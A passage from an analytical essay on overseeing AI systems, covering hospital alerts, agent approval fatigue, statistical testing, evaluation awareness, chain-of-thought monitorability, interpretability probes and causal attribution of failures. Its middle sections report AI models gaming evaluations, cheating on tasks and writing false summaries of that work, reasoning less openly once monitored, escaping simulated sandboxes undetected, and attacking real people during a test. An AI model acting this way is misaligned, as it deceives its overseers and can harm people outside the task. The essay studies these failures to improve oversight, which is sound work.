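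The system can also influence a decision without making it. One clinician who tried SepsisLab said of its suggestions, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". If clinicians run only the tests it suggests, they may miss a result that would have changed their minds. Their explanation of the diagnosis could be true and still leave out why they ran no other tests.

Buijsman's argument assumes that clinicians remain good at choosing tests, although he notes that they will still be able to interpret tests even if they lose that skill. Zhang and colleagues warn that depending on such a system could make staff less vigilant. A clinician therefore has to know that the list of tests is a selection, and the hospital has to find out what the list leaves out. The hospital could order a fuller set of tests for a random sample of patients and see how many diagnoses change.

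A similar dispute has arisen over another use of AI at ACC. Libatique's *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* reports that claimants' advocates are concerned about how the insurer ends support for long-term claimants and uses AI to help choose cases for review. In Insurance Business' *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern*, a spokesperson says the AI identifies people who may benefit from a further review, to make sure they get the right support. It also recommends next steps. Even if staff make every decision, someone whose case the AI selects faces a review that others don't, and may reasonably want to know why it chose their case.

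### When the system acts for itself

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, make this separation harder. An agent that edits a file or sends a payment has already acted on its own output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current designs make people worse at supervising agents.

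An agent's user often has to approve the agent's actions while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can review them, and it keeps asking for permission. After enough requests, people stop reading closely, which Mitchell and her co-authors call approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the task, so they become less able to recognise mistakes.

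Training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, agents may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses for thought. An agent could ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation, or require explicit checks before a serious action. They also assign much of the work to the organisations that use agents, which could:

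- plant known errors in an agent's work, and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training;
- have staff regularly do the task without AI;
- enforce breaks and divide long or high-stakes tasks among several people;
- keep anyone who benefits from an approval from being the person who gives it;
- watch for reviewers who spend less and less time on each case but approve just as many.

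This divides oversight among several people, as Gaube and colleagues do for hospitals. Someone above the reviewer has to know how well the reviewing works, because the nurse can't be expected to notice that her own attention has declined over six months.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation, but they have not tested their measures together. They acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to satisfy the measure. If a hospital expects a nurse to spend thirty seconds on each page, she can leave it open that long without reading it.

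A person still doesn't have time to approve every step of a fast agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues propose limiting what an agent may do without permission, having software check whatever doesn't require human judgment, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together.

The human then makes much of the decision before the agent starts. The person who sets the agent's limits has to know which files, accounts and tools it can reach and which of its actions are irreversible, but does not need to know why it will choose each step. The nearest equivalent to ACC's approval-only rule is to let the agent act without asking only when the action is easy to reverse. But steps that are harmless separately can cause damage together. For example, an agent with permission to read patients' records and send email could leak the records without exceeding either permission.

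Reviewing actions in groups may catch this if the person sees the group before the agent sends the email. But that person is again checking a machine's output, so by Green's standard the organisation still has to show that people can do such checks well.

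## Whether good performance can be known from outputs alone

An overseer without explanations needs other evidence that the system performs well. Most of this evidence comes from testing, in which people give the system cases, compare its outputs with the right answers and count the mistakes. A low count is evidence that the system performs well in conditions like those of the test. But conditions on a hospital ward change, and some recent AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, so they could behave differently in use.

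### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital tries an alert on n patients and it makes no mistakes. If the alert's true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent of each other, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest plausible failure rate by setting that probability to 5% and solving for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The 3 in the numerator comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

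A failure rate of up to one in 1,000 may be good enough for a ward, but it would allow 20 failures a day in a system that handles 20,000 tasks a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. The bound also applies to the patients as a whole. If only 60 of the 3,000 took beta blockers, the bound for them is 3/60, or 5%.

Test cases can easily fail to be independent. Three thousand readings from 100 patients give the hospital much less evidence than one reading each from 3,000 patients, because a model that is wrong about a patient at midnight will probably be wrong about the same patient at one o'clock. A vendor can also spoil a test by reusing it. If its engineers fix each mistake and rerun the same cases until no mistakes remain, they have shown only that the alert can handle those cases.

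The formula's most important assumption is that the patients in the test resemble the patients the alert will be used for. Running more trials from the same source can't show whether this is true.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The assumption often fails because of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere, such as the snow behind the wolves. In a medical case reported in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to detect pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

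The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. It scored 0.815 on images from a third institution, in Indiana. The researchers also found that a network could identify an image's institution more than 99.9% of the time. A program that ranked the images from the first two institutions by origin alone, ignoring the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the same measure.

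Testing at another hospital exposed the weakness without anyone looking inside the network. But the lower score could have had other causes, such as different patients. To find out how a network recognised the hospital, the researchers made heatmaps, which highlighted the corners of the images, where radiographers place a metal marker to show left and right. The heatmaps helped explain the weakness.

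Critics of opaque systems more often cite the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. Rich Caruana and co-authors described the case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several kinds of model on the same patient records. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. A third model, which produced rules that people could read, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers recognised that this pattern arose because patients with asthma received intensive care. They assumed that the network had learned the same thing, and decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

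The researchers found the fault by reading a rule in a different model, not by looking inside the network. They could then have confirmed it from the network's outputs, by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk went up, but without the readable rule they might not have thought to try. A trial on patients could have revealed the danger only if hospitals had let the network decide whom to send home and counted the deaths.

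The X-ray case supports reliabilists, since a test under new conditions caught the problem. The asthma case supports their critics on a narrower point. When existing practice has kept the cases that would reveal a danger out of the records, someone who can read what a model has learned may notice the danger even though no safe test would show it.

### When conditions change after the test

In 2021, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described a case of drift in a model that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn of sepsis. When COVID-19 patients arrived in 2020, fever no longer had the same relationship to bacterial sepsis, and the model began to raise false alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off that April.

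A hospital can often detect a change in its patients or equipment by monitoring the AI system's inputs. But in Michigan the meaning of a symptom had changed, and a hospital can detect that only by comparing the system's outputs with what happened to the patients.

That comparison takes time. Suppose an alert normally misses 10 of the 100 patients who deteriorate in a hospital each month. The number missed will vary by about 3 from month to month by chance alone, so 12 misses would be unremarkable and 20 would warrant an investigation. If only ten of those patients each month took beta blockers, the hospital would need many months to notice a modest change in the miss rate among them.

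The alert also changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. If a page brings a doctor in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the hospital then records the page as a false alarm. The alert therefore looks less accurate when staff respond well. If a vendor retrained the model on those records, the model could learn to rate such patients as low risk, the same mistake as in the asthma case. To judge the alert, the hospital has to record what the doctor found and did, as well as whether the patient got worse.

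### Systems that can recognise a test

The risk model on the ward receives a few readings, and nothing in them distinguishes a test from ordinary use. A language model working as an agent receives much more information, including instructions, files and names, and can detect signs that the task is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines advanced models before their release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

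A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) calls this "evaluation invariance". Anthropic looked for signs that awareness did change behaviour. An investigator reviewed transcripts of a model's tests, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcripts. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much. An overseer needs that estimate to know how far to discount the good results.

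A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The results cover one task and one added sentence, which was chosen because it had seemed to matter most in earlier tests.

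The same suspicion can make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Good results alone can't settle that, because either cause would produce them.

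Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight. Suppose a model completed 3,000 trials without a failure but suspected a test in 96% of them. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in those trials is 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the bound calculated from all 3,000. This count is cautious, since many models may behave the same way when they suspect a test. But to count the other 2,880 trials in full, the testers would have to show that the suspicion did not change the model's behaviour.

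Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its case for safety that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Written reasoning as a source of knowledge

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who can read those steps has more information than the result alone provides. If an agent deletes a file, its reasoning may show whether it thought the file was a duplicate or wanted to remove evidence.

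*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning revealed, which suggested that they might also be bad at disguising it.

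Some of that reassurance has since faded. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that some of the properties it tracked had weakened faster than AISI anticipated.

One of those properties is a model's need to write down its working. AISI measures the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without doing so, using the time a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技, earlier models could solve only problems of up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.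 AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and co-authors, links the change to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track progress in pretraining by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some changes to model architecture also improve this ability. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper acknowledges that reasoning without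 written steps and control over writing are both imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but it concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

This matters because developers are trying to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. Even a company that chose not to train a model to hide its reasoning could hardly stop making its models better at prediction.

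A monitor that cannot see a model's reasoning has only its actions to judge. AISI tested such a monitor on models it had asked to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

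Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The quantity they increase is mutual information, written here for reasoning C and output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's approval, so it gives the model no direct incentive to please one. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried the reward on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved in all three. Whether it would work as well on the largest commercial models is unknown. The reward also addresses what models write, and a model that can solve a hard problem without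 writing out its reasoning may still have little need to do so.

### What looking inside adds today

If neither behaviour in tests nor written reasoning is enough, researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. For years many hoped to explain whole networks, part by part. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from that ambition to practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning.

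Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one of the newer tools. They start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a set of activations, h, into a description in ordinary language. The other sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the difference between

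h and R(V(h))

where V produces the description and R the reconstruction. A description that leaves out what matters makes the reconstruction worse, so the pair learns to put information into the text. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Nobody could have learned that from its output or its written reasoning.

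But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A pair could in principle recover the activations from text that misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their case studies by other methods. An auditor can use the descriptions as leads but still has to confirm them.

A simpler tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one kind of internal activity from labelled examples. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, and probes that detect it as it happens. A probe can raise an alarm even if nobody understands the network, but its users have to test it to learn how often it misses. If it catches all of 300 known cases of cheating, the 3/n bound still allows it to miss 1 in 100, provided that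 future cheating produces the same kind of internal activity. Overseers who rely on a probe must therefore validate the probe instead of the model, which may be easier.

Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may become less informative. Such monitors would mainly serve specialists. A nurse or a claims officer would see at most a warning that an output needs checking.

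### How far better testing can go

A reliabilist can accept all of this. Durán's definition of reliability covers real use, so a model that behaves well only in tests is unreliable by that definition. The reliabilist can then respond to each failure with better validation, by trying the system at another hospital, measuring results for small groups separately, or repeating the tests when conditions change. This approach even works in part for evaluation awareness. The comparison between 34% and 7% came from changing one line of the instructions, with no access to the inside of the model.

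For a system like the ward's risk model, the reply largely succeeds. The model can't distinguish a trial from a working night, so each night adds evidence about real use. The hospital can find most faults if it keeps good records and checks them. The main exception is faults like the asthma one, for which the hospital needs someone with medical knowledge to look at what drives the score.

The reply is weaker for an agent that can recognise a test, because it may behave differently in real use. Its behaviour in real use is the best evidence, but collecting that evidence means allowing real failures. To show that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, someone would have to check 3,000 ordinary tasks and find no failures. A company can do that for work it can undo, such as draft reports, but not to learn how often an agent leaks patients' records, because a leak can't be undone.

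An overseer also has to check outputs well enough to judge performance. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice at first thought the graders had bugs, because the model's summaries of its solutions sounded honest. Comparing the summaries with the code showed that they were false. An overseer who read only the summaries would have recorded a success each time.

Overseers could also make tests and real use harder to tell apart, so that an agent has reason to behave well everywhere. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Constant monitoring of real work would remove one difference between it and tests. But agents may respond to the monitoring itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they learned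 that a monitor was watching. Uncertainty about what is real may also make a model less careful. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

When a system can tell a test from real use, an overseer can't know from test results alone that it performs well. She also needs evidence that its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. This evidence may come from checked samples of real work, from the system's reasoning while that remains informative, or from specialists who read its internal activity. Until she has it, she has to limit what the system can do without permission. Somebody may therefore have to look inside the system to find out whether it performs well, though the overseer doesn't need to know which part produced a particular output for this purpose.

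## Whether an outcome can be traced to one component

Suppose the hospital's investigators have a full record of the night the patient collapsed, and find mistakes in the score, the summary and the nurse's decision to cancel the page. They may still disagree about which mistake caused the outcome, because there are several sound ways to divide an outcome among its causes.

### When two causes would each have been enough

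Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for a particular act. Under this but-for test, the nurse's cancellation of the page was a cause of the delay if the doctor would otherwise have come. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes two well-known problems with the test.

Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have started the fire. Neither passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it. The other problem is preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though she broke the bottle.

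Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl solve the first problem by letting investigators change other facts before applying the test. The match counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if lightning had not struck. A further condition keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause in the same way, because his rock never hit the bottle.

The answer also depends on which facts investigators include. Both throws count as causes if they record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, but only Suzy's counts if they also record which rock hit the bottle. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which description of events is better. It also means investigators can't find a cause they left out of their description. For example, if the hospital's description of the night doesn't mention staffing, no calculation will show that the ward had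 too few nurses.

### One outcome, three answers

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this idea into a number. A component's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component alone. A component that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five of the winner's voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and gets 1.

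Those six degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of the result. To get shares that add up to 1, investigators can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. They imagine the components joining one at a time, credit each with whatever changes when it joins, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

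Here n is the number of components, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out component i. The value v(S) is 1 if the outcome occurs when only the members of S act, and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose the hospital adds a safeguard to the alert. The system now cancels a page only if the nurse asks it to (A) and at least one of two programs classifies the patient as stable. One program uses the sensor data (B) and the other uses the notes (C). One night the nurse mistakenly asks the system to cancel a page, both programs wrongly classify the patient as stable, and no doctor comes.

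The page would have gone out if the nurse had not cancelled it, so her degree of responsibility is 1. Correcting B alone would not have changed the outcome, because C also agreed. The outcome depends on B only if investigators suppose that C disagreed. That is one change, so k is 1 and B's degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C's degree of responsibility is also 1/2.

The Shapley value is based on the six orders in which A, B and C can join. A completes the outcome in the four orders where B or C joins before it: BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. B completes it only in ABC, and C only in ACB.

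| Component | Passes the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the nurse | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| B: the program that reads the sensors | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C: the program that reads the notes | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The question of which component drove the outcome therefore has several correct answers. The but-for test identifies a single change that would have saved this patient. The degree of responsibility also assigns some responsibility to the programs, whose mistakes hid each other's effects. If a hospital and its vendors had agreed to split the cost of compensation, the Shapley value would be a suitable way to divide it.

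The hospital can't decide what to repair from these numbers alone. The nurse scores highest on all three measures, but the hospital installed the programs because nurses make mistakes. Saving this patient would have required correcting both programs, although correcting one might save another patient on a night when only that program is wrong.

Degrees of responsibility don't measure guilt either. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to have, given what they knew before acting. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the nurse reasonably believed there was a 5% chance that the patient was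 getting worse, and knew that the programs would agree with her, her degree of blame would be 0.05. Chockler and Halpern add that a moral judgment would also have to consider people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

### How much the human changes

These measures look back at one event. Before giving a nurse the power to cancel pages, a hospital may want to know how much her decisions will usually affect what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share of a joint decision by how unpredictable the final action remains once the system's output is known:

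human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's output and Z is the action that follows. H(Z) is the entropy of the action, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after someone learns the output. The human's share is 0 if the output always predicts the action and 1 if the action is independent of the output.

Imagine a bank whose system recommends approving half of all loan applications and refusing the other half. A loan officer must sign every decision, and overrules the system in one case out of 100, equally often in each direction. Half the applications still end in approval, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

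−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08

The officer's share is therefore about 8%. It would be about 1% if she overruled one recommendation in 1,000 and 0 if she signed everything, though she would be in the loop in all three cases.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies possible targets and an operator who decides whether to attack. In their model, the operator's share drops below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as good. If they ignore the time available, the share is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or attacks unless the operator stops it. The share can rise when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, because the operator then has a reason to discount the system's advice.

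The model assumes that the operator knows how good the system is and uses it as well as possible. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested what people actually do. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging whether rectangles were intact items, which were mostly short, or defective ones, which were mostly long. A red or green light showed a system's classification of each item. Half the students had a harder version of the task, in which the lengths of the two groups overlapped more. Every student worked with both a less accurate and a more accurate system.

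| Student's task | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the more accurate system relied on their own judgment far more than they should have according to the model. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

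A large human share doesn't prove good oversight. A loan officer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. A small share may still be valuable, since an officer with a share of 8% might be correcting the ten worst mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. The measure shows whether a person changes decisions, and the bank has to check separately whether those changes are improvements. But if the share is close to 0, the bank can't claim that the officer's signature makes much difference.

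### Finding the mistake in a long log

When several AI agents work together, an investigator may have to search more than a hundred steps for the one that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and asked three experts to find the "decisive error" in each, meaning the mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, or the earliest such mistake if there were several. The experts needed about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

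The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When it read a whole log at once, it named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, but it still found the step in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, it almost never found the exact step.

The results were more useful in aggregate. In one system with several failures on record, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve, even if they couldn't reliably diagnose any particular failure. The hospital is in a similar position if it notices forty missed collapses among patients on beta blockers.

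Newer methods select more carefully what the model reads. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where one agent passed work to another. In tests with two newer models, it found the exact step 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the best competing method, while processing 66% to 90% less text. Recording what each agent received, as well as what it produced, also helps. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that these fuller records brought gains of up to 76.5% on the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

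Low scores may also mean that the question has no single answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced specialists independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. Someone who expects an agent to search the web first will fault a step that looks reasonable to someone who would have started by writing code.

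In and colleagues then had models rank the steps and compared the rankings with the number of specialists who had marked each step. A perfect match would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The researchers conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are. That seems right, but the disagreement among specialists also limits what any investigator can tell an overseer. A developer can start with the steps that everyone marked and should treat the rest as opinions about how to do the task.

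Researchers can plant an error in a run so that the failure has a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. But planted errors can be too easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that read each step without the rest of the run found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% in one of those systems. The classifier had probably learned what planted errors look like. On another benchmark, it did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors but worse on natural failures, so a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a method can explain a real failure.

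The search for a faulty component can also include people and equipment. *POIROT* (2026) uses a simulated medical team in which the fault may lie with an AI doctor that misreports a patient's pain, with hardware, or with a parent who presses for more treatment sessions than the protocol allows. Each of seven components could be faulty or sound, which gives 128 possible answers.

### Parts that cover for each other

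Engineers can also search a single network for the part responsible for an outcome. In ablation, they disable a part, for example by replacing its activity with an average value, and measure how much the output changes. This is a but-for test, so it too can miss a part's contribution when another part can do the same job.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and the researchers identified 26 that help it choose "Mary". A few of these heads copy the name into the answer. When the researchers disabled those few, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

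Like Billy's rock, these backup heads do little while the main heads are working, but they make the main heads look unimportant in a but-for test. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). The model they studied had not been trained with random parts switched off, a common technique that might have explained the backups.

Engineers can also test a part with activation patching. They run the model on two sentences that need different answers, save a part's activity from one run, and insert it into the other. If inserting one head's activity from the sentence whose answer is "Mary" makes the model answer "Mary" in the other run, that head carries enough information to change the answer.

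Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the direction of the test matters. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Inserting one head's activity from a successful run into a failing run will repair the answer, so the head looks important. Inserting its activity from a failing run into a successful run will change nothing, because the other head still works, so the same head looks unimportant. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Engineers who test in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

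Engineers could disable parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. There are 10,296 pairs among 144 attention heads, and an exact Shapley calculation would involve 2¹⁴⁴ groups, so engineers have to estimate the result from a sample of groups. The ward's alert has only four stages, which make 16 groups, so a vendor could test them all if it could rerun the system and find a fair way to simulate the nurse.

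Even when engineers correctly identify the layer that produced a mistake, they may not know which layer to change to fix it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues used a form of patching to find where language models store facts, then edited the models to change those facts. Knowing where a fact was stored gave them almost no information about which layer would be best to edit.

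### The flight before the crash

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the knowledge needed to stop a failure can differ from the knowledge needed to prevent the next one. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

This account is based on the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta. Mechanics had just installed a replacement sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high because of a mistake during an earlier repair. A stall warning began at takeoff and continued throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim motor that MCAS was using,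 switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. They then adjusted the trim by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

The crew did not know that MCAS existed or that the new sensor was wrong. Like operators following the symptom-based guidelines for nuclear plants, they recognised what the aircraft was doing and used a remedy that worked without a diagnosis.

However, in the maintenance log they recorded only disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light for the control system. They did not mention the continuous stall warning or that they had switched off the electric trim. Engineers in Jakarta flushed parts of the system that measures air pressure, cleaned an electrical connector, found no fault in ground tests, and left the faulty sensor in place. The next morning another crew faced the same failure, did not switch off the electric trim,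 and crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

To keep passengers safe on the first flight, the crew needed to know that the trim was moving by itself and how to stop it. Finding the faulty sensor to make the aircraft safe for the next flight was the engineers' job, but they depended on the crew for a full account of what it had seen and done. An alert showing that the two sensors disagreed would have helped the engineers identify the fault, but Boeing had failed to enable it correctly on this aircraft.

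The committee listed nine contributing factors, including the miscalibrated sensor, the reliance of MCAS on a single sensor, the lack of guidance for pilots, the incomplete log entry and the second crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. It did not give them percentages. If all nine had been necessary for the crash, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/9. Those numbers would be correct, but they wouldn't show that redesigning the software should take priority over revising an airline's log forms.

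The case is also limited as an argument for acting on symptoms. The first crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and the committee found that the missing guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing a similar failure switched off the electric trim, but they couldn't move the trim by hand at high speed. They switched the power back on and crashed, killing 157 people. So an overseer can do without a diagnosis only if she can recognise the problem and knows a remedy that works in the conditions she faces.

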